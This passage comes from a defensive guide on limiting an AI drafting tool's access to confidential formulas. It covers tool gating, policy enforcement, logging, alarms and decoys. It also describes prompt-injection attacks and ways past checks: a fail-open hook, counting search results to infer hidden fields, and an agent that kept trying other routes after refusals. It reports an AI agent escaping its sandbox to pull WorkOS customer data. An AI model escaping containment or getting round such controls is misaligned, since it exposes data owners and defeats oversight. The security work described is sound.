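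On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. The agent also completed 77.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 71.1%, though each task took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. Most of the attacks that still worked were instructions to visit a web page. AgenTRIM normally treats reading as low risk, so it left the page-reading tool available.

That default would be wrong for the coatings company, where the main danger is someone reading a formula. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that tools for retrieving confidential information can be high risk, and they let each organization set its own labels. Anyone buying a product like this should ask how it classifies read-only tools.

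Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, uses a written description of what each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The software works out the steps to the goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step. It doesn't use a second model to judge calls. A risky tool appears only after a trusted source has confirmed a particular fact. For example, `send_email` stays off the list until the user or a verification step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted source can confirm the fact, the software prompts a person for help.

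Researchers tested seven hosted models on 80 tasks with attacks hidden in emails and files. When the software chose tools only by usefulness, the attacks caused a dangerous call in 25% of trials. With the gate, they caused none, and the models completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool. The gate's design nearly guarantees the first result, because a model can't use a tool that the server refuses to run. The gate fails if hostile text can forge the confirmation, and it doesn't prevent misuse of an available tool. If the coatings company gives the model a way to send replies, only the salesperson's click should make it available.

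### When the list is too short

These restrictions can stop the document tool from doing its job. In Betser and colleagues' tests, a simpler tool filter that comes with AgentDojo reduced completed tasks from 71.1% to 62.8%. At 200 documents a day, that drop would mean about 17 more failures. AgenTRIM also completed far fewer tasks when Betser and colleagues labelled every tool high risk. In Iyer and Babu's tests, one badly chosen setting made the software block half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

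Models also react differently when they can't proceed. In the label experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it finished only 19.9% of scenarios without extra guidance. Stopping is safe but doesn't help a salesperson with a deadline much. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist, doing so in 96 scenarios without labels and 296 with them, and the share of scenarios it finished fell from 82.0% to 45.2%.

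A tool list that is too short can drive salespeople to outside chatbots, just as a missing field can. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of least-privilege systems to measure wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

The coatings company can rerun its 50 old requests with the new list and have salespeople compare the drafts. It can also add a fifth tool, `report_missing_data`, which records what the model couldn't find and does nothing else. This gives the model a harmless option when a lookup fails and shows the salesperson which part of the reply to write by hand.

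## Checking each call and filtering the response

The four remaining tools can't answer the customer's question about repainting over rust, because the answer is in the laboratory's test reports, not the datasheets. Suppose the coatings company adds a tool, `find_test_reports`, which takes a topic from a fixed list. The laboratory keeps its reports in an old system without field permissions, so an account that can open a report can read all of it, including the raw materials. Many reports also concern unreleased products.

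The enforcement point here has to narrow the request and filter the response, as well as accept or reject calls. If it could only accept or reject the search, either the model would receive formulas or the customer would get no answer.

### One request through the enforcement point

The steps below follow Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a design described in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026). J. Moreno asks the document tool for a reply about rust, and the model calls `find_test_reports` with the topic "rust".

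1. The platform that runs the document tool attaches an identity to the call: the technical-reply tool, acting for J. Moreno. The identity comes from the signed-in session, because a misled model could otherwise claim to be a tool with wider access.
2. A piece of software called a connector translates the call into terms that a policy can use. Here the action is "list", the resource is "test reports", and the connector knows which fields a report contains. The enforcement point refuses any call that the connector can't translate.
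3. The enforcement point permits the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. While it holds a call, nothing reaches the laboratory's system.
4. It narrows the query by adding "released products only" and a limit of 20 reports. It joins its own conditions to the model's with "and", so nothing in the model's request can widen the result.
5. It sends the query with the laboratory system's credential, which the model never receives.
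6. It checks every report that comes back and drops any it shouldn't pass on, in case the old system ignored a condition. If 48 reports on different formulations mention rust, and released products are no more likely to appear than others, about 3 remain.
7. It removes every field that isn't on the approved list.
8. It masks sensitive text in the fields that are left. In the "Remarks" field, for example, it replaces percentages with "[removed]".
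9. It cleans up the rest of the response, such as totals and error messages, and passes the result to the model.

The order matters. Step 6 needs to know whether a product has been released, and step 7 may remove the field that contains this.

Removing a field is much more reliable than masking text. Once the software has removed the raw materials, they can't be in that response. Masking depends on predicting how people will word things, and a rule for percentages would miss a remark such as "cut the hardener by a fifth". The company should therefore remove the "Remarks" field unless replies need it.

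The connector also needs an accurate description of each response, which many tools don't provide. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. Somebody has to write and maintain the descriptions for the rest.

### The owner's ceiling

Two people know something useful about this connection. The laboratory manager knows what the reports could reveal, and the programmer knows what the tool needs. Each can write a policy:

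```
OWNER POLICY, by the laboratory manager, for every tool
  permit   listing test reports
  hold     listing reports on fire resistance, until a chemist approves
  rows     released products only
  keep     product_code, surface, result, test_date, remarks
  mask     percentages in remarks
  limit    50 reports

BUILDER POLICY, by the programmer, for the technical-reply tool
  rows     tests from the last five years
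  keep     product_code, surface, result, remarks
  limit    20 reports
```

The enforcement point returns only reports that meet both row conditions, includes only the fields on both lists, and applies the lower limit on the number of reports. In this example, the model receives four fields from at most 20 reports.

The builder's policy can only narrow what the owner's policy allows. If the programmer adds `raw_materials` to the builder's list, nothing changes, because the field isn't on the owner's list. If the programmer raises the limit to 5,000, the tool still gets 50 reports. If the owner hasn't permitted an action at all, the enforcement point refuses it, whatever the builder's policy contains.

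Millstone and colleagues prove that a builder's policy can't widen access in this design, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof assumes that every call passes through the enforcement point and that the connector translates calls correctly. The design also can't protect the company from an owner's mistake. If the laboratory manager adds `raw_materials` to the list by accident, every tool will receive the field unless its builder has excluded it.

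### Where the check runs

A company can put the check in several places. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested four of them with one policy, using a system called Oathpost that Shaw built:

| Place | What the check can see |
|---|---|
| A wrapper in the tool's own code | Every argument, but not the network destination |
| A gateway in front of an MCP server | The tool's name and arguments |
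| A proxy on the network route | The destination and the main fields of the request |
| A hook that a coding agent runs before each call | What the agent reports about the call |

When two places could handle the same test case, their decisions matched except when an argument contained a whole number of about 9 quadrillion or more. In that case, the hook never checked the call against the policy.

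The outcome then depended on whether the system was set to fail closed, refusing a call when it can't get a decision, or fail open, letting the call through. Oathpost fails open by default and raises an alert, so a model could have got an unchecked call past the hook by writing one very large number. A company with formulas to protect should choose fail-closed and accept that replies will stop whenever the policy service is down.

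Checking each call takes little time. The median delay on Shaw's laptop ranged from 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper to 91.8 for the gateway. At the gateway's median delay, checking 600 lookups would add less than a minute a day. A gateway also suits the coatings company because it can filter the response, which a hook that runs before the call can't do.

### The Redpanda study

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, a software company that runs a fuller version of this design in production, so they have an interest in showing that it works. Their August study tested a simplified version on mock copies of Jira, which teams use to track work, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They ran 71 tasks three times under each of 17 conditions, for a total of 3,621 trials. Each condition combined an AI model with a form of protection.

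The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

| Share of trials | No data rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same rules plus enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
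| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules led the models to disclose less but barely changed what they read. A tool returns a whole record before the model can apply any rule to it, so the model can only avoid repeating the protected part. If an outside vendor hosts the model, any formula in the record has already left the company when the model receives it.

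#### What happened to the work

With enforcement, the models fulfilled 60.9% of tasks, compared with 79.1% without it. Much of this drop was intentional, because the policy was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the models fulfilled none of those twelve. They fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks that needed filtering and 90.0% of the five that needed none.

The "safe and useful" row is fairer to enforcement because it counts only permitted work that a model finished without a security failure or a revealing hint. By that measure, most of the work the models completed with prompt rules alone was unsafe. But the tasks were chosen to trigger the policy, and five ordinary ones are far too few to estimate how often enforcement would interfere with normal work.

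#### Paired estimates

The percentages in the table also give extra weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. The 71 tasks fell into 35 groups of related tasks, the largest of which had 12. When Millstone and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without enforcement and weighted every group equally, enforcement cut security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the answers were useful. Using the judgments of a second model, GPT-5, the gain in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2).

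Enforcement also worked against an attacker that adapted. On 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played someone trying to extract protected data and could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. It caused a security failure in 74.9% of completed conversations with prompt rules alone and in 0.9% with enforcement.

#### Reviewing the final answer

Many companies prefer to have a second model check each finished answer. Millstone and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewing them. Security failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, compared with none under full enforcement. The reviewer could block an answer, but by then the protected data was in the first model's context and any forbidden change had already been made.

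The reviewer also made 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced useful answers with refusals. The models fulfilled fewer tasks with this late check (58.7%) than with enforcement (66.2%).

#### What each layer added

Another part of the study added the protections one at a time, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt rules:

| Protections in force | No security failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
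|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on calls and whole records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking whole fields and guarding changes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Controls on whole records failed in more than half of the trials because a record the model is allowed to read can contain a field it is not allowed to read. The coatings company's records of released products, for example, contain such fields.

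The last layer caught passwords and similar secrets in text the model was allowed to read. The 100% means the patterns matched every secret in these tests. A chemist's remarks are less predictable than a password, so the company shouldn't expect the same result with them.

#### How far to trust the results

The near-total drop in security failures is believable because a model can't read a field that other software has removed. Millstone and colleagues also released their transcripts and analysis code. A fault in the mock systems affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but excluding those trials changed the estimated reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

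The study provides weaker evidence about real installations because it used mock systems, which have tidy data, and connectors written by hand for those systems. A company's own connectors could omit a field or describe it wrongly, and its policies could grant too much access.

### Inference from permitted answers

In only 4 of the study's 1,065 trials with full enforcement, the model's answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered its context. The models had worked out the address from a person's visible name and the organization's usual address format, in some cases while explaining why they couldn't disclose it. No filter on the response would have prevented this.

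Another model learned about the contents of a hidden email field by counting search results. It searched for records whose address contained "@partner" and got two. It then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one record for each. The enforcement point had masked the address in every response, but the database still matched the searches against the real addresses. The automatic checks didn't count this as a failure because no protected value had appeared.

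A formula is harder to guess than an email address, but the coatings company's product codes are predictable. They run MX-410, MX-420, MX-430, so a model can guess that MX-440 exists. If the tool returns "not permitted" for MX-440 and "not found" for MX-445, it confirms the guess. It should return the same response for both.

A more serious risk is that the number of results could reveal what hidden fields contain. If `find_test_reports` let the model filter on any field, the model could search for reports on MX-410 that mention a particular resin. One result would mean that the product contains the resin, and none would mean that it probably doesn't. The tool avoids this by accepting only a topic from a fixed list. The policy can still select rows using hidden fields, such as release status, because the model can't change those conditions.

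For reports that need flexible filters, Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing to answer questions about very small groups, and limiting the number of related queries, though they tested none of these. An enforcement point also cannot control what the model writes in its final answer, so somebody at the coatings company still has to read the reply before it goes to the customer.

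### Progent

The laboratory manager and the programmer can write their policies by hand because the document tool's job is fairly predictable. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses assistants whose tasks vary too much for handwritten policies by having a language model write a new policy for each task.

If Moreno asks for a reply about using MX-410 over rust, Progent might begin with these rules:

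```
allow  find_test_reports               when topic = "rust"
allow  get_released_product_datasheet  when product_code = "MX-410"
allow  save_draft
```

Ordinary software checks each call and blocks any that the rules don't allow. It tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

Now suppose the test reports show that MX-430 works better on rust. The policy-writing model proposes a rule to allow access to the datasheet for MX-430. Before the rule takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one wouldn't. It finds one, so Progent treats the change as an expansion and asks for approval. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically. Hostile text in a report might fool the policy-writing model, but it can't widen the agent's access without approval.

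Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent. They used GPT-4o and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user.

| | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from writing down what the task needs before the agent reads any outside text. Only 6% of later changes to the policy expanded it. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

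Progent can also apply fixed company policies before the task's policy, which can't override what they forbid. These fixed policies resemble the owner's ceiling, but they cover only calls. If `find_test_reports` returns whole reports, Progent will allow the search and the model will receive the formulas. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that affect only the text an agent writes.

#### Policies that depend on earlier calls

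Progent's rules apply to one call at a time. Sapien (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), built mainly at Google, can also take earlier calls and their results into account. For example, a Sapien policy could allow datasheets only for products that appeared in the test reports. The tool could then look up the MX-430 datasheet without asking anyone, but only after the search had returned that product.

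Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether each policy would permit the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. A plain list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

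A company with a single-purpose document tool may not need any of this. Tiffany and colleagues accept that policies written in advance suit such tools.

### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a system called SEAgent. Someone labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. SEAgent then tracks how information moves between tools during a task. One policy blocks a call to a tool that changes something and has moderate or high sensitivity if unverified outside text led to the call.

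With these policies, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests. Without protection, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. On ordinary tasks, SEAgent made about as many correct calls as the unprotected agent. It raised false alarms in none of the tasks with one or two tools and in 5.1% of tasks with three or more. When Ji and colleagues switched on the component that stores earlier conversations, average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% without protection.

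The coatings company would need to choose its labels carefully, because a customer's specification is unverified outside text and `save_draft` changes something. SEAgent will block every reply that follows from a specification if `save_draft` is labeled moderately sensitive, but that policy will never block a draft if the label is low. The company would need a more specific policy, such as one that blocks `save_draft` after the model has received raw-material data.

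SEAgent also allows a call when no policy matches it. That is convenient for ordinary work but risky when a programmer adds a tool and nobody writes a policy for it. The three designs differ on this and on whether they filter responses:

| | Redpanda's prototype | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The data's owner and the tool's builder | A model for each task, plus optional fixed rules | An administrator, using labels |
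| When no rule applies | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Removes fields from responses | Yes | No | No |

For a tool connected to formulas, the prototype's choices are the right ones, even if the company builds them with different software.

### Human approval

Redpanda's design, Progent and SEAgent can all pass some decisions to a person, while Sapien returns its refusals to the agent. Human review becomes less reliable when there are too many requests, because people stop reading them carefully. Researchers call this approval fatigue.

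Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also tested 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

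Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, supports the same conclusion. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported incidents. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

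Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading bank transactions. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked only 39.6%. The rule writers chose "ask me" in 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

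The coatings company shouldn't leave these rules to individual salespeople. The laboratory manager can decide once that no tool may read raw-materials data, so nobody has to refuse the request while busy.

#### What the approver should see

A request that looks harmless on its own can complete a forbidden series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hostile text leads the agent to copy full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the file contains data the user did not want to send.

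In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four approval screens. Half of the decisions were about unsafe requests. When the screen gave a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24.2% with the best screen, which showed the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence explaining that the file came from full invoice data, with links to the evidence.

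Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide with better screens, with a median of 33 seconds for the best one and 16 for the short description. They still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so approval isn't a dependable barrier even with a good screen.

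For the coatings company, a useful approval request might read, "This reply quotes a 2019 fire test on MX-430. The customer asked about a hospital. Approve the quotation?" A chemist couldn't make an informed decision from "Allow `save_draft`?" because it leaves out what the reply quotes and what the customer asked about.

#### Holding few calls

Approving 600 lookups a day at 33 seconds each would take five and a half hours, compared with about two minutes for four searches about fire resistance. The company should therefore permit or refuse nearly all calls automatically and hold only those that need human judgement for a person to review.

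The tool can also ask users to approve larger units of work, such as a finished reply. Most of the 15 systems covered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval of every command or call, but some ask for approval of a whole plan at once. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans partly because they want different work done, but they still seem to read them.

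An approval should apply only to the exact call the person saw. If the model changes the topic or the customer afterwards, the enforcement point should request approval again, and if nobody answers by the deadline, it should refuse the call. Millstone and colleagues add that an approver can't override the owner's ceiling. Their released prototype can hold a call but can't resume it, so they didn't test this part of the design.

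A refusal also has to cover other routes to the same data. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests from an agent, which kept trying other approaches. If a chemist refuses a search for fire test results, the model might look for them on the shared drive. The laboratory manager's policy should therefore cover every tool that can reach the reports.

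Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises. If the chemist has approved every fire-resistance search for three months, the laboratory manager should look at a sample of them and decide whether to permit such searches automatically.

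## Monitoring tool calls and cutting off access

The enforcement point checks each call separately. It correctly permits a lookup of MX-410, but it will also permit the next 2,499 lookups, even if a thief makes them all at 3 a.m. To catch this, the coatings company needs to log the document tool's calls and set alarms based on that log. Someone must also be able to switch the tool off quickly.

### What to record

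Suppose J. Moreno asks for the reply about repainting over rust. The log might contain:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| User | J. Moreno | Finding everything done in one person's name |
| Program | Technical-reply tool | Telling the tool's calls from Moreno's own |
| Credential | Number 0317 | Listing every call made with a stolen credential |
| Task | Reply 20881 | Checking whether the call served a real request |
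| Tool and arguments | `find_test_reports`, topic "rust" | Seeing what the model asked for |
| Policy decision | Allowed, owner's policy version 14 | Finding mistakes in the policy |
| Records and fields returned | Reports 2207, 3150 and 3391; product code, surface, result | Establishing what left the database |
| Destination | Emailed to customer 1187 | Finding out who has the information now |

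Each entry also needs the time. Nobody knows the destination when the model makes the call, so the software adds a second entry with the same task number when Moreno sends the reply. The log should identify the credential by a number and never contain the key itself.

The records and fields listed in the log are its most useful part after a theft. Without them, the company knows that somebody searched the test reports but has to assume the worst about what they found. The log also needs to include refused calls, because they may be the first sign of an attack.

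Surapani and colleagues recommend similar fields, and cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. A complete trace can show that the search came from Moreno's session, but hostile text in a customer's file may have prompted the search, so the company shouldn't assume that Moreno wanted it.

The log takes up little space. If the tool makes 1,200 calls a day and each entry takes a kilobyte, the log will grow by about 300 megabytes over a year of 250 working days.

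### Writing the log outside the model

Ordinary software has to write the log of tool calls, because a model's account of its own actions is generated text. The model could leave out a call or describe it wrongly, and hostile text could cause it to do so. The enforcement point is a good place to write the entries because every call passes through it.

The credential that adds log entries shouldn't be able to read, change or delete them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the logs of the Salesloft Drift thefts survived the attacker's clean-up.

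Hash-chaining, one of the methods Surapani and colleagues list, makes tampering with a log easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an intruder edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash or delete the most recent entries. The company can detect both by copying the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes.

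The core database should keep its own log. If the enforcement point logged 600 product lookups on Monday and the database logged 900, 300 lookups bypassed the enforcement point. The company needs to find out why, because somebody may have stolen the tool's credential or a programmer may have built a shortcut.

### Keeping secrets out of the log

A log that stores every response in full becomes a second copy of the data. With the pilot's settings, five days of such logs would contain 3,000 complete formulation records, including some repeats, and these copies would probably be less well protected than the originals.

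Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that in October 2026 an attacker copied a set of coding-agent traces. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had shared the traces with Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others, and the attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The traces were for training models, but like audit logs, they recorded what agents had done.

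A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with those, the attacker got into some of Cursor's business software and found more credentials, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team. The attacker then used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of an Anthropic extension on a server that supplied Cursor's users. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received one.

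Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed, so even a few secrets in a large store can be enough for an attacker. Most of the traces dated from 2025, which suggests deleting them sooner would have reduced the damage.

Warp, which makes a tool for directing AI coding agents, also had agent logs exposed that month through an attack on a vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026) reports the Warp chief executive's estimate that roughly 1% of users may have been affected, which would be about 8,000 people based on the at least 800,000 users Warp lists. The company didn't say whether the logs contained credentials.

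The coatings company can avoid most of this by logging which records and fields the tool received, but not their values. An investigator with permission can look up the values in the core database. Since values change, each log entry should also include the record's version number. For unreleased products, the log should use an internal record number instead of a name like "MX-900 Marine".

Logging a hash of each value instead offers little protection for short values. If a salt-spray result is a whole number from 0 to 4,095, anyone with the log can hash all 4,096 possibilities and see which one matches.

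Logging a tool call's arguments takes more care because the model writes them. An argument that is a topic from a fixed list is harmless, but a refused call might contain anything, including a password that the model found in a file. The company can replace anything that looks like a credential before saving the log entry. If investigators need the full text of refused calls, the company can keep it in a separate store that few people can open and that deletes everything after, say, two weeks.

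The company should keep the main log much longer. An intruder who copies records slowly may take more than a month, and a 30-day log would be missing the start of the copying. A year seems reasonable for entries without values. Those entries still contain employees' names, so the company should restrict who can read them and record who does.

Removing values from the company's log does not remove them from the prompts and responses that the tool's vendor may keep, so a buyer should also ask who else receives copies.

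### The WorkOS incident

WorkOS sells sign-in and access-control software to other companies. Its sales and customer teams used an internal tool that combined data from its customer records, support system and customer conversations. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October | First confirmed unauthorized access to the tool's API |
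| 30 October | Bulk retrieval of records; an employee notices unusually high use of a connected system, and WorkOS removes public access to the tool |
| 30–31 October | WorkOS secures the tool's authentication and revokes or replaces credentials for connected services |
| 2 November | WorkOS publishes its first notice and begins notifying customers |
| 3–5 November | A security researcher accepts responsibility and provides evidence |
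| 6 November | WorkOS publishes its findings |

The exposed data included contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS found no effect on data outside its sales and support systems, and an independent forensics firm confirmed this finding.

WorkOS identified four gaps. The tool's API was reachable from the internet, although only employees needed it. The API accepted a predictable credential meant for programmers' own computers, and WorkOS's controls had failed to keep that credential out of the live version. There was no limit on how fast a caller could request records. WorkOS's monitoring did not detect the first access or the bulk retrieval. The retrieval had already finished when the employee noticed the high usage.

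WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but not this one. The coatings company could have a similar problem if it restricts its new portal and leaves the pilot running.

WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported that the intruder had used AI-assisted hacking software, and it linked to reports of real attacks with such software. The researcher then came forward and explained that an AI agent had escaped its isolated test environment. The researcher had been running security benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that test systems for weaknesses, and hadn't meant the agent to contact WorkOS.

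The finding that this agent was responsible looks well supported, because the forensics firm and WorkOS matched the researcher's evidence against WorkOS's logs. It depends largely on the researcher's word that the incident was an accident and that the researcher deleted the data without sharing it. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), neither side has publicly explained how the agent escaped.

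WorkOS evidently had useful logs, but nothing alerted anyone to their contents. An alarm on 25 October would have given WorkOS five days to act before the bulk retrieval. According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS blocked internet access to all the tools it had built for internal use on 31 October, and it is now adding alerts for unusual access patterns.

### Alarms and volume caps

An alarm alerts a person to a possible problem, while a cap blocks further requests. WorkOS's bulk retrieval was over before anyone noticed it, so reading an alarm the next morning can be too late.

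Monitoring and access cutoffs should both be based on the number of records retrieved, not the number of calls. The coatings tool normally looks up 600 records in an eight-hour day, or 75 an hour, with one record per call. If the pilot's account still exists, a thief could use it to copy the whole formulation table in 80 calls. That is only five more than the tool makes in a normal hour, so software that counts calls could miss the theft.

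If the company sets an alarm at 300 records an hour, four times normal use, a patient intruder can stay just below it. A cap of 1,200 records a day is much tighter:

| Limit on the account | Time to copy 40,000 records | Time to copy 2,500 released records |
|---|---|---|
| None, at one 500-record call a second | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Alarm at 300 records an hour | 5.6 days | 8.3 hours |
| The same alarm, plus one for any use outside working hours | 16.7 working days | Just over 1 working day |
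| Cap of 1,200 records a day | 33 days | 2.1 days |

These figures assume the intruder gets the whole daily allowance. If salespeople use half of it on working days, the intruder's copying takes up to twice as long.

Under the cap, somebody would need about a month to copy the full table but only two days to copy the released products, so the company has that long to notice. Lowering the cap wouldn't help much, because a cap below 600 would stop ordinary proposals. A trade fair could push legitimate use over 1,200 on a given day, so somebody needs authority to raise the cap for that day.

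Counting different products, as the portal does for each salesperson, gives a better signal, because a thief has little reason to fetch the same record twice. If the 600 lookups on a normal day cover only 150 different products, the company can set the limit at 300 a day. Copying the released products would then take over eight days.

Caps on how fast an account can read records matter most for accounts that need wide access, such as the one the label-printing program uses. They matter less for the proposal tool because its new account can't read the unreleased records.

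### False alarms

A company can also buy software that scores each call for suspicious behaviour. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. With 1,200 calls a day, that means 12 false alerts daily, or 240 in a month of 20 working days. If one call a month is hostile and the software catches it, only 1 alert in 241 is real. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take two hours a day. People would soon start closing them unread, much as they approve permission requests without reading them.

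One way to reduce false alerts is to score whole tasks instead of single calls. With 200 proposals a day, the same 1% error rate produces two false alerts a day. Another is to require two warning signs before alerting anyone. If each sign is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.01% of calls, or about once every eight working days. In practice the errors are often related. For example, a trade fair can produce both high volume and late hours. The software would also miss an attack that produces only one sign.

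Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* finds that the same signals catch human and AI intruders, but that the two operate at different speeds. Sophos sells detection products, but its finding fits the WorkOS case, where high volume exposed the agent. When a signal has few false alarms, the software should suspend the credential immediately and let a person review the suspension afterwards.

### Earlier warning signs

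The coatings company can write several specific alarms because its tool's normal behaviour is so regular:

- **Queries that count records.** In the Drift thefts, the attacker counted records before exporting them, and ADGM, the authority for Abu Dhabi's financial centre, published examples of the queries. A proposal never requires a count, so a single such query is suspicious.
- **Lookups without documents.** Every 3 product lookups should lead to one proposal. If 900 lookups produce 200 proposals, about 300 of them need an explanation.
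- **Product codes in order.** Salespeople rarely need MX-410, MX-420 and every code after them in sequence.
- **A familiar credential in a new place.** A key that the portal's server normally uses shouldn't suddenly appear on another network.

The last one matters because a stolen credential is still valid. In October 2026, an attacker with an AI vendor's credentials read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber's alerts never fired, and Uber cut the vendor's connections two days after the access, when the vendor notified it. After its own incident, Cursor expanded network restrictions so that stolen credentials wouldn't work outside their intended location. Where a service supports such restrictions, they are better than an alarm.

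### Decoy records

A decoy is a false record that no legitimate task needs, so almost any attempt to read it deserves attention. The coatings company could add 40 invented formulations to the table, with plausible names and ingredients.

Decoys work well against a patient intruder. Suppose an intruder copies records in random order and stays within the cap of 1,200 a day, so that copying the whole table would take 33 days. On the first day, the intruder reads about 3% of the table and has about a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) of missing all 40 decoys. The company therefore has about a 70% chance of an alarm that day, and about a 96% chance by the time the intruder has copied 3,000 records.

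PostgreSQL doesn't run triggers when somebody reads a record, so the enforcement point has to compare the returned records with a list of decoys. The stored lookup can make the same check in case somebody uses a stolen credential directly. The list has to be secret, or an intruder will skip the records on it.

Backups and search indexing read every record, including the decoys, so they will set off the alarm unless the company exempts them. A thief who steals an exempt credential can then read the decoys without setting it off. Decoys can also interfere with real work. A report on average raw-material costs has to leave them out, and nobody should be able to offer a customer a coating that exists only as a decoy.

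The company can also plant a decoy credential, such as a key that grants no access, in a text file on the shared drive. The Drift and Cursor attackers both used or searched for credentials in data they had copied, so a similar attacker might well try the key. Any use of it would show that somebody had read the file, even if they read it on a vendor's system that the company can't monitor.

### Why accumulated access is hard to limit

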